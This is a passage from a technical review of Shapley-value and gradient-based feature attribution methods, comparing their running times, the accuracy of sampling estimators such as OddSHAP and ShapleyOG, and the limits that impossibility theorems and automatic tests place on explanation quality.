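These figures count only the explainer's training. Training the surrogate took another 362.03 minutes, which the paper lists under KernelSHAP. Including it raises the break-even point to about 2,330 images against KernelSHAP and 1.2 million against integrated gradients. Imagenette has about a fifth as many training images, and its explainer took 146.49 minutes to train. Without the surrogate's training time, its break-even points were about 135 images against KernelSHAP and 166,000 against integrated gradients.

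An explainer learns to explain one model, so its owner has to retrain it when that model changes. If the CIFAR-10 classifier changed every day, FastSHAP would have to produce about one explanation a minute, averaged over the day, to save as much time over KernelSHAP as its training took, and more than nine a second to do the same over integrated gradients. Training the surrogate and the explainer would take 17.6 hours of each day on the same hardware, although starting from the previous day's networks might shorten this.

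To reduce training time, *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) uses one network as both the surrogate and the explainer. Training took 30% less time than FastSHAP's on CIFAR-10 and 54% less on Imagenette, but about 50% longer on the two smallest of the paper's ten tabular data sets.

Another test simulated a network-attack detector whose owner retrains it daily. Over a week, LightningSHAP took up to 70% less total time than FastSHAP for training and explaining. But DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, which need no training, were about as accurate as FastSHAP. The average errors for the week, on the paper's scale, were 0.26 for LightningSHAP, 0.29 for DeepSHAP, and 0.30 for both GradientSHAP and FastSHAP. Permutation sampling, which is much slower, had an error of 0.02.

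The case for an amortised explainer is even weaker when the data has few features. On a census data set with 12 features, computing exact Shapley values took 66 seconds per 1,000 rows. Training FastSHAP took 1,723 seconds, long enough to compute exact values for about 26,000 rows. Once trained, FastSHAP took 0.018 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 0.040 for GradientSHAP, but GradientSHAP had about half the error. FastSHAP would have to explain about 78 million rows before its total time, including training, fell below GradientSHAP's.

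### Why other studies found smaller gaps

Napolitano and Cagliero repeated the FastSHAP image comparison on an A6000, a newer graphics processor. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KernelSHAP took 5,907 seconds and integrated gradients took 132. KernelSHAP therefore took about 45 times as long as integrated gradients, compared with about 500 times in 2021. KernelSHAP ran 4.6 times as fast as in 2021, while integrated gradients took 2.4 times as long. The newer processor could explain why KernelSHAP ran faster but is unlikely to explain why integrated gradients ran slower, so the software or settings probably differed too.

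*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) reported an even smaller gap on medical data. For 2,500 retinal images, SHAP took 6,389 minutes and integrated gradients took 3,903, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio was 1.9 for hospital discharge notes and 9.0 for heart recordings.

The last of these ratios is doubtful. For heart recordings, the paper's table lists GradCAM at 56 minutes and integrated gradients at 16, but the text describes GradCAM as especially efficient because it needs only one gradient per explanation. If the two entries were swapped, the ratio of SHAP's running time to that of integrated gradients is 2.5.

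The ratios were small partly because the researchers tuned both methods for explanation quality. They tried 64 to 1,024 path steps for integrated gradients and 512 to 8,192 coalitions for SHAP. Each step can take as much computation as up to five evaluations, so 1,024 steps can take as much as 5,120 coalitions. Integrated gradients took 94 seconds per retinal image, about 1,700 times as long as for a CIFAR-10 image in the 2021 study. SHAP's time rose less than sixfold, from 27 to 153 seconds. Because integrated gradients was so slow, FastSHAP made up for its 3,597 minutes of explainer training after about 2,300 images instead of 800,000.

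The number of path steps in integrated gradients can change which method is faster. *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) adapted DeepSHAP to networks that calculate with complex numbers, which are common in radar and medical imaging. On handwritten digits, the adapted method took 132 milliseconds per image, compared with 22.6 for integrated gradients and about 5 for the plain gradient. On radar images, with a larger network, the times were 380, 302 and 57 milliseconds. Integrated gradients used only five steps and took roughly five times as long as one gradient. At that rate, 50 steps would take about 226 milliseconds for digits and 3 seconds for radar images, so integrated gradients would be slower than the adapted DeepSHAP on both.

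The choice of gradient method affects running time just as much. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that, for neural networks on tabular data, explaining a test set took about 33 seconds with DeepSHAP, about 2 seconds with integrated gradients and less than 0.1 seconds with gradient times input. DeepSHAP was therefore about 16 times slower than integrated gradients and more than 330 times slower than gradient times input. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports 0.63 seconds per film review for the plain gradient and 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients.

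| Source | Model or data | Methods compared | Ratio of running times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | KernelSHAP and integrated gradients | 499 |
| Napolitano and Cagliero | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | KernelSHAP and integrated gradients | 45 |
| Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath | Retinal images | SHAP and integrated gradients | 1.6 |
| *AGOP-IxG* | Tabular data | DeepSHAP and integrated gradients | about 16 |
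| Napolitano and Cagliero | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | DeepSHAP and integrated gradients | 2.4 |
| Eilers and Jiang | Radar images | DeepCSHAP and integrated gradients, 5 steps | 1.3 |
| Eilers and Jiang | Radar images | DeepCSHAP and plain gradient | 6.6 |

Running time does not always rise in proportion to the sampling budget. Wang and colleagues timed KernelSHAP on three networks with 40 samples and with the default number, which is more than 50 times as many. The time rose only 6- to 12-fold, presumably because of fixed overheads and more efficient batches. On one network, KernelSHAP took 1.3 times as long as DeepSHAP when it used 40 samples and 13 times as long when it used the default number.

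Some gradient methods are hard to run in batches. Guided integrated gradients must compute its points one at a time because it chooses its path as it goes. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), each of its steps took about 20 times as long as a step of ordinary integrated gradients. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), another variant took about 12 seconds per image because it needed an average of 2,040 steps, while the other methods used a fixed number such as 200.

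### Savings from exact algorithms

When a model's structure allows an exact algorithm, the slow alternative is often another Shapley method. Lundberg and colleagues used TreeSHAP on a tree ensemble that predicts kidney failure from 333 features. They estimated that with sampling instead, the ordinary Shapley values for their experiments would have taken almost two days of processor time, and interaction values, which score each pair of features, would have taken more than three years.

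These estimates required the standard deviation of the scores across repeated runs to fall below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. A looser target would have reduced the estimates considerably. But the timing tests favoured sampling, because they used a single background row and counted only the time spent running the model.

The number of features most affects the running time of methods that list every coalition. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) compares this approach with a faster algorithm for one family of statistical models. Both return exact values. With 12 features, listing every coalition took 1.35 seconds and the faster algorithm took 0.33. With 22 features, they took more than 2,600 seconds and 0.62 seconds, so the ratio rose from about 4 to over 4,000. Listing every coalition did not finish within five hours with 25 features,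 while the faster algorithm handled 100 features in a few seconds.

Gradient methods have a smaller speed advantage over these exact algorithms. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports only a sevenfold difference in running time between TreeSHAP and an approximate gradient on a tree ensemble that screens circuits for malicious changes.

### What a timing report should disclose

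A running time means little without the error reached, because any sampling method runs faster with fewer samples. In the census test by Napolitano and Cagliero, an improved version of KernelSHAP took 6.2 seconds per 1,000 rows and DeepSHAP took 0.043, a 140-fold gap. But KernelSHAP's error was 0.003 and DeepSHAP's was 0.078. KernelSHAP could therefore have matched DeepSHAP's error with far fewer samples, which would have made the gap much smaller.

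A report of running times should also name the model and the hardware. In *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical systems, runs of 300,000 model evaluations took about one hour for one-dimensional problems and 8.5 hours for irregular meshes. The researchers used four computing clusters with different processors and warn that their times depend on the machine.

Batch size affects measured running time because a graphics processor may be partly idle when it handles one input at a time. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* sets a good example by reporting the processor, the network, the batch size of 64 and the time per step, so a reader can estimate the time for a different number of steps.

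For Shapley methods, the size of the background set can matter more than any of these. In the FastSHAP study, KernelSHAP took 453.69 minutes to produce 1,000 explanations with a single all-zero reference image. With 100 background images and no other change, it would have taken about a month.

Training times should cover every network a method relies on, including any surrogate. Napolitano and Cagliero list 20,447 seconds of training for KernelSHAP on CIFAR-10, although KernelSHAP itself requires no training. This was presumably the time to train a surrogate, and it is more than three times as long as KernelSHAP then took to explain 1,000 images.

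## How computing budget affects the accuracy of Shapley estimates

In a fixed amount of time, a more efficient Shapley estimator can produce a less noisy explanation by using more samples or extracting more information from each one. This is the strongest technical argument that speed improves quality, but it applies only to estimation error, not to faithfulness or usefulness.

### How sampling noise changes rankings

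For the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature adds 0 if it comes first in the ordering and 1 if it comes second, so its marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across random orderings. Averaging over 100 random orderings gives a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 10,000 orderings.

Sampling error matters most when two features have similar scores. Suppose two features have exact Shapley values of 0.12 and 0.10, and each feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across orderings. After 100 orderings, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the estimated difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07, more than three times the true difference of 0.02. The estimates then put the two features in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

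The errors in the two features' scores may not be independent, because each ordering contributes to both scores. If either feature alone is enough to change the prediction, whichever comes first gets the credit, so an ordering that raises one score lowers the other. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the two errors are always equal and opposite.

| Orderings | Model evaluations | Standard error of each score | Wrong order, independent errors | Wrong order, opposite errors |
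|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 39% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.016 | 19% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Ranking two features correctly takes far fewer samples when their Shapley values are further apart. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, keeping the risk of ranking them wrongly below 5% takes about 3,400 sampled orderings for a gap of 0.02, but only about 135 for a gap of 0.1. A user who only wants to separate the important features from the unimportant ones may therefore need little computation.

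Other estimators follow the same rule. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean squared error of both weighted averages and KernelSHAP-style regressions is approximately a variance divided by the number of sampled coalitions. The variance depends on how the estimator samples coalitions and how well it approximates the value function with a simpler function, such as a linear one. The estimator can calculate the simpler function's Shapley values exactly, so only the part the approximation misses adds noise. Most of the recent improvements either choose better coalitions or use a better approximation.

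### Pairing coalitions and fixing their weights

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. When sampling orderings instead, it pairs each ordering with its reverse. In the x1·x2 example, a feature adds 0 in one ordering and 1 in its reverse, so a single pair gives the exact score of 1/2.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works in general. They split the value function into an odd part and an even part. For a coalition S with complement Sᶜ, these are

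odd part = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2

even part = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

and the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The function x1·x2 + x1 at (2, 3), whose Shapley values are 5 and 3, illustrates this.

| Features present | Value | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In the odd part, x1 adds 5 and x2 adds 3 whichever comes first. In the even part, each feature adds −3 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its average contribution is zero. All the variation between orderings therefore comes from the even part, and pairing cancels it. When three or more features interact, the odd part can vary between orderings too, so pairing reduces the noise without eliminating it.

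One drawback of pairing is that half of the evaluations are no longer independent samples. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing could in principle be less accurate than unpaired sampling, but it was more accurate on every data set in their comparison.

The SHAP package already pairs most coalitions. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, found that when the number of features is even, it leaves only the coalitions with exactly half the features unpaired. They corrected this and also removed the noise that came from the regression weights.

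KernelSHAP weights a sampled coalition by the number of times the sampler drew it. If the sampler happens to draw one coalition three times and an equally likely one only once, the first gets three times the weight. Olsen and Jullum replace this count with its expected value, given that the sampler drew the coalition at least once. For a coalition with probability p and L independent draws, the expected value is

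L × p / [1 − (1 − p)ᴸ]

With 100 draws, this gives a weight of 2.31 to a coalition with a probability of 0.02 and 1.05 to one with a probability of 0.001. The weights are this close because most coalitions as rare as the second do not appear in the sample, and those that do must also represent the missing ones. Using the probabilities themselves as weights would wrongly give the first coalition 20 times the weight of the second.

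Olsen and Jullum tested their changes on three models with known Shapley values: a tree ensemble with 10 simulated features, a linear model with 20, and a random forest that rates red wines from 11 chemical measurements. They repeated the sampling 150 to 500 times. For the same average error, the new method needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP package, 25% to 50% fewer than ordinary paired sampling, and 50% to 95% fewer than unpaired sampling. In one test with the tree ensemble, the new method was as accurate with 250 coalitions as the package was with 500.

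These savings come from the new weights and the pairing correction together. The correction makes no difference for the wine model, which has an odd number of features, so that model's improvement over the package comes from the weights alone. Reaching an average error of about 0.003 on that model took roughly 800 of the 2,048 possible coalitions. That error is small compared with the 11 scores, which together moved a typical prediction by 0.44, an average of 0.04 each. For the three wines that the paper plots, 100 to 200 coalitions already gave scores close to the exact ones.

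### Fitting only the odd part

KernelSHAP's linear regression cannot represent interactions between features. Adding every three-feature interaction would take 161,700 extra terms for a model with 100 features. Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, adds only a few of these interactions and leaves out every term in the even part.

OddSHAP first evaluates a set of paired coalitions and fits an ensemble of decision trees that predicts a coalition's value from the features in it. It uses the trees to estimate which odd-sized interactions matter most. It then fits a regression with those interactions and the individual features, using about one term for every ten coalitions, and calculates the Shapley values from the coefficients. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

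The researchers tested OddSHAP on eight models with 14 to 101 features and explained 30 predictions from each. For five of the models, the table gives the mean squared error of three other estimators as a multiple of OddSHAP's. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP. RegressionMSR also fits trees to the coalition values, then uses the samples to correct the trees' errors.

| Model | Features | Coalitions | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR |
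|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model | 14 | 1,440 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Photographs, vision model | 16 | 1,705 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer, tree ensemble | 30 | 2,281 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| Health survey, tree ensemble | 79 | 5,864 | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Crime rates, tree ensemble | 101 | 11,126 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so it would need about 21 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP on the crime model. OddSHAP's advantage over LeverageSHAP grows with the budget. With 10,000 coalitions, OddSHAP's error was at least six times lower on every model and 62 times lower on the cancer model. When the budget is too small for the regression, OddSHAP is no better than the existing methods.

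An estimator that makes stronger assumptions can do even better if they hold. One competitor assumes that features interact only in groups of four or fewer. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on the cancer model but about 35 times OddSHAP's on the language model. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among many features are negligible in their tree ensembles but substantial in the neural networks.

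### Choosing coalitions adaptively

All the estimators described so far use a sampling method that is set before any coalition is evaluated. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli et al., 2026) instead uses the values already calculated to select the next coalition to evaluate. For example, if changing a feature barely affects the output, two coalitions that differ only in that feature have nearly the same value, so evaluating both would waste time.

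ShaplEIG models the value function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model treats two coalitions as similar when they differ in few features, and learns from the data how much each feature matters to this similarity. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Evaluating a coalition with a very uncertain value may reduce this uncertainty only slightly, and in the tests, picking the most uncertain coalition often did worse than picking at random.

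The tests covered 15 problems with 8 to 101 players and allowed at most 512 coalitions. In nine of the problems, the players were features, groups of training data or model settings, and evaluating a coalition meant retraining a model. ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as the established estimators on all 15, except over short ranges of the budget.

This accuracy takes a lot of extra computation, mostly to relearn the similarity settings as new values arrive. Relearning them took up to about two minutes per step in problems with up to 16 players and up to about 25 minutes in larger ones. That may be acceptable if each evaluation requires retraining a large model, but not if it only requires running a small classifier.

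*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduced this overhead by combining adaptive selection with a model of only the odd part of the value function. The method evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs, which lets it model the odd part with half as many data points. The time for the slowest matrix calculation grows with the cube of that number, so this step becomes up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG also relearns the similarity settings only when the number of coalitions reaches a power of two, such as 1,024 or 2,048.

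The overhead fell by a factor of 233 to 1,634 across 15 problems, while accuracy stayed about the same on average. For the crime model with 2,048 coalitions, it fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget tested, from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and sometimes needed only about half as many coalitions as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

### When the estimator's own overhead matters

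Halving the number of coalitions halves the total time only if evaluating them takes up nearly all of that time. On the larger problems, ShapleyOG spends about 15 minutes on its own calculations for 8,192 coalitions. If each coalition takes 0.01 seconds to evaluate, the evaluations take only 82 seconds, and ShapleyOG's own calculations take 11 times as long. If each takes one second, the evaluations take 2.3 hours, and ShapleyOG's calculations add about a tenth to that.

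Rundel and colleagues found that OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy in less total time than ShapleyOG when each coalition takes 0.01 seconds to evaluate. At 0.1 seconds or more per coalition, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time. In the FastSHAP study, KernelSHAP took about 0.011 seconds per coalition on the ResNet-50 image classifier, so OddSHAP would probably be the better choice for that classifier.

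The comparison may also favour ShapleyOG on graphics processors, because it assumes the same time per coalition for every estimator. OddSHAP can evaluate all its coalitions in large batches, whereas ShapleyOG needs the results of one pair before it can choose the next.

Drawing the sample can itself take noticeable time. In Olsen and Jullum's test with 20 features, ordinary paired sampling took about 81 million draws to find all 1,048,576 coalitions, because many draws were repeats. The SHAP package includes the most likely coalitions automatically and needed only 2.3 million draws. A count of model evaluations would not reflect the extra draws or the time they took.

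### Spending the saved time on the value function

A user who needs fewer coalitions can use the saved time to evaluate more background rows. By linearity, a marginal Shapley value is the average of the single-baseline Shapley values for each background row. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.2 across rows, the average over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.02, even if the estimator evaluates every coalition. That equals the gap between the features scored 0.12 and 0.10. If an estimator needs half as many coalitions, the user can average over 200 rows with the same number of model evaluations, which reduces the standard error to 0.014.

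The time could also be used to compute a conditional value function, which accounts for correlations between features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. A conditional value function is difficult to compute because it requires estimating, for every coalition, how the absent features depend on the present ones.

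In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared two ways to estimate a model's output when some features are absent. Monte Carlo methods draw plausible values for the absent features, run the model on each draw and average the outputs. Regression methods, like FastSHAP's surrogate, train a second model to predict the output from the present features alone.

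The simulated data had eight features with a known distribution, so the researchers could calculate the true conditional values. They explained 250 predictions using all 254 coalitions other than the empty and full ones, drawing 250 samples for each coalition. This took 250 × 254 × 250 = 15,875,000 model evaluations. For a model with smooth curves and interactions, the method that ignores correlations between features took 35 minutes and 41 seconds of processor time. Drawing from a fitted normal distribution, which accounts for those correlations, took 36 minutes and 59 seconds, less than 4% longer. A set of flexible regressions took under two minutes, including training.

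The method that ignored correlations was accurate when there were none, but often the worst when they were strong. Assuming a normal distribution worked best in most of the tests, but the simulated data were normally distributed, which is rarely true in practice.

The researchers therefore also used four real data sets. Because the true Shapley values were unknown, they measured the mean squared difference between the estimated coalition values and the model's full predictions. A lower score indicates a more accurate conditional value function, although the lowest possible score is unknown.

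| Data set | Features | Score, ignoring correlations | Processor time | Best score | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 8.68 | 1.4 minutes | 1.17 | 2.3 minutes |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 38 seconds | 0.126 | 2 seconds |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.145 | 4 hours | 0.071 | 9.4 hours |
| Census incomes | 14 | 0.041 | 1.2 hours | 0.026 | 35 days |

The abalone data have the strongest correlations, all above 0.775, and show the largest improvement. More computation did not always help. On the abalone data, a neural network reached the same score as the regressions, 1.17, but took almost four days, about 2,500 times as long. On the census data, a simpler regression scored 0.033, achieving about half of the improvement in 2.6 hours instead of 35 days.

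### Errors that more samples cannot reduce

More samples bring an estimate closer to the Shapley values for the chosen value function, whether or not that value function suits the question. For example, a model might return x1 and ignore x2, where both features average zero, equal 1 for the input being explained, and have a correlation of 0.9. The marginal Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Under the conditional value function with normally distributed data, knowing only that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9. Feature x2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45, and x1 gets the remaining 0.55.

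A user who wants the conditional values but computes the marginal ones is therefore off by 0.45 for x2. In a larger model with the same gap and a standard error of 0.05, the typical total error would be √(0.45² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.453. Using 100 times as many samples would reduce it only to 0.450.

A plain gradient has no sampling noise, but it measures something other than Shapley values. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1/2 each. A single random ordering, the smallest possible sample, gives either (0, 1) or (1, 0), so both scores are off by 0.5. The gradient is (2, 1), which is off by 1.5 and 0.5, so it is a worse estimate of the Shapley values here than a single ordering.

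## What theorems and automatic tests say about explanation quality

Computing exact attributions instantly would eliminate estimation error, but users would still need to know what they could conclude from the scores. Many want to know whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, or whether the model responds to the feature at all. For a flexible model such as a neural network, exact Shapley values and exact integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better answer to either question than random guessing. Slower methods also do not consistently do better on automatic tests, which score attributions without human judges.

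### Different models with the same scores

Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 when the feature is 0 (the baseline) and 1 when the feature is 1 (the input). A complete attribution must add up to the change in output, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the feature a score of 1. The table shows three models that fit this description.

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
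|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| The smaller of 3x and 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |

All three scores are correct, but someone who sees only the score cannot tell what a small increase in the feature would do.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

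The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline data lie outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black baseline image normally does. Second, the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks can do this. Linear models cannot, but the usual attribution methods do recover their behaviour.

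Under these assumptions, a model can have any behaviour near the input together with any score. This is because the one-feature function can stay fixed near the input while it changes further away, where the baseline data lie. That changes the average output on the baseline data, and therefore the score.

Therefore, if a rule for telling rising models from falling ones by their scores recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, it recognises some falling model at most 20% of the time. Answering "rising" 80% of the time without looking at the scores would do just as well. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result, but that conclusion does not follow from the values.

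This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still be right for most models, but they can be wrong quite often even in a simple family. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of 1, and baseline data with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the exact score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, or for about 30% of the models.

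They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and explained 20 inputs per data set. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations of the input. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

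The SHAP scores in these tests were estimates, based on 500 coalitions and 100 background rows for the tabular data, so sampling noise may explain some of the errors. The questions also favour methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient always shows whether the model is sensitive to a feature. The theorem does not count against using Shapley values to measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

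### Running the model instead

A more direct way to answer questions about nearby inputs is to run the model on them. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output changes by 0.01 at a point at least 0.01 from either end of this range, it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.02 wide around that point, which is 40% of the range. One query at a random point in the range therefore detects the change with a probability of at least 40%, and five independent queries detect it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. A model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm, because its output doesn't change.

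Testing ten features together is harder because a random query must fall in the right stretch for all ten at once, which has a probability of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 model evaluations are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, for example when an auditor checks whether ten watermark pixels affect a diagnosis.

With ten features and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP at its default setting covers all 1,024 coalitions in about 102,000 evaluations, roughly five times as many as the direct test needs. It would return exact Shapley values for that background set, but these would not answer the auditor's question. Knowing a limit on how fast the model's output can change does not help, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

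Direct queries also scale poorly with the number of features. By the same reasoning, testing 20 features together would take about 200 million evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no test can do much better in the worst case, although real models may have structure that makes the search easier.

### Exact scores that rank the wrong feature first

The same difficulty arises with yes/no features, which cannot change by small amounts. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two such features.

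| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), and its output is 1. As long as x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so only a change in x1 can change the prediction.

The value function averages the prediction over the possible values of the absent features, all equally likely. It equals 3/4 with neither feature present, 1 with only x1, 5/4 with only x2, and 1 with both. Adding x1 first raises the value by 1/4 and adding it second lowers it by 1/4, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding x2 first raises the value by 1/2 and adding it second leaves it unchanged, so its Shapley value is 1/4. These scores are exact, yet they give all the credit to x2, which cannot change the prediction.

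The misplaced credit can be as large as we like. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the first two outputs with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which makes the scores 0 and α for any non-zero α (the example above has α = 1/4). In a three-feature decision tree from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), only the first feature can change the prediction, but its exact score is 0, while the other two features score 0.083 and −0.5.

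Whether such scores are wrong depends on the question they are meant to answer. For someone who does not yet know x1, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and the Shapley value includes this increase. The critics use a stricter standard, in which a feature is relevant only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. This standard counts every possible input, however unlikely, so a feature could be relevant because of a combination that never occurs in practice. Still, the scores of 0 and 1/4 would mislead a person who wants to know what would have to change to get a different decision.

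Gradient methods give mixed results. The outputs in the table fit the formula −1/2 + 1.5·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·x1·x2. This formula is multilinear, so integrated gradients averaged over the same four reference inputs also gives 0 and 1/4. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is (−1/2, 0), which is nonzero only for the relevant feature. But if the model returns 1 when either feature is 1, the formula becomes x1 + x2 − x1·x2, and the gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both features. Both features are relevant by the critics' standard, and Shapley values correctly give them equal, positive scores.

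### What the repair costs

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function with one that equals 1 if the features in a coalition guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, it is 1 for every coalition that contains x1 and 0 for the rest, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. They prove that with this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

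However, a guarantee is harder to check than an average. For certain logic circuits whose structure makes averages easy to compute, ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time, but computing the repaired scores is NP-hard. For some other models, even ordinary Shapley values are hard to compute. Random sampling is also less useful for checking a guarantee. If one input in a million breaks the guarantee, a sample of 10,000 random inputs will contain no violation 99% of the time, though the same sample would estimate the average output well. The repaired scores can be computed in polynomial time when the model is a table listing the output for every input, but the table grows exponentially with the number of features.

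A modification that needs less computation removes some of the errors. It replaces the model with one that returns 1 if the prediction matches the original prediction and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. In the two-feature example, this gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The unmodified software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version never did. The extra running time was negligible. But the modification is not guaranteed to work, and it makes no real difference for models whose output is already yes or no. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists several ways in which exact scores mislead for such models.

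Marques-Silva and colleagues later proposed a way to estimate the fully repaired scores, and they describe the method as efficient in practice. The six trees show that changing the value function can correct a ranking with almost no extra computation.

### Deletion, insertion and known answers

Theorems and small examples cannot show how often attributions fail on real models, so researchers also use automatic tests. The exclusion and inclusion scores in the FastSHAP study came from two common kinds of test. Deletion tests remove the highest-scoring features first, and a low average output is a good result. Insertion tests add those features first, and a high average output is a good result.

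Both tests can give the wrong ranking a better score. In the two-feature example, removing a feature means setting it to 0. The exact Shapley values rank x2 first, while the repaired scores rank x1 first.

| Feature first in the ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1, 1, −1/2 | 0.50 | −1/2, 3/2, 1 | 0.67 |
| x1 | 1, 3/2, −1/2 | 0.67 | −1/2, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

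Starting with x2 gives the lower average for deletion and the higher average for insertion, so both tests favour the feature that cannot change the prediction. Removing x1 raises the output, which a deletion test counts as a failure. A test that counted changes in either direction would favour x1.

The results of these tests also depend on what replaces a removed feature, as Shapley values do. An image classifier may lose confidence because a half-black image looks unlike its training data, not because the missing patches mattered. Retraining the classifier on masked images reduces this problem, but the test then measures a different model. Replacing features with zeros can also favour attributions that use a zero baseline. Because these tests use only the order of the features, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as scores of 0.51 and 0.49.

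A known-answer test compares attributions with a formula the researcher used to generate the data, so it doesn't require removing features. If the researcher explains a model trained on the data, a poor result may mean that the model never learned the formula, in which case a faithful attribution should disagree with the formula. Explaining the formula itself solves this problem, but there may still be no single right answer. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the credit for x1²·x2 differently, so the method that scores best will be the one whose answer the researcher treats as correct.

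These tests are most informative when the answer is simple, such as when the formula leaves out a feature, and less informative about how to divide credit among features that interact.

### Fast and slow methods on four security systems

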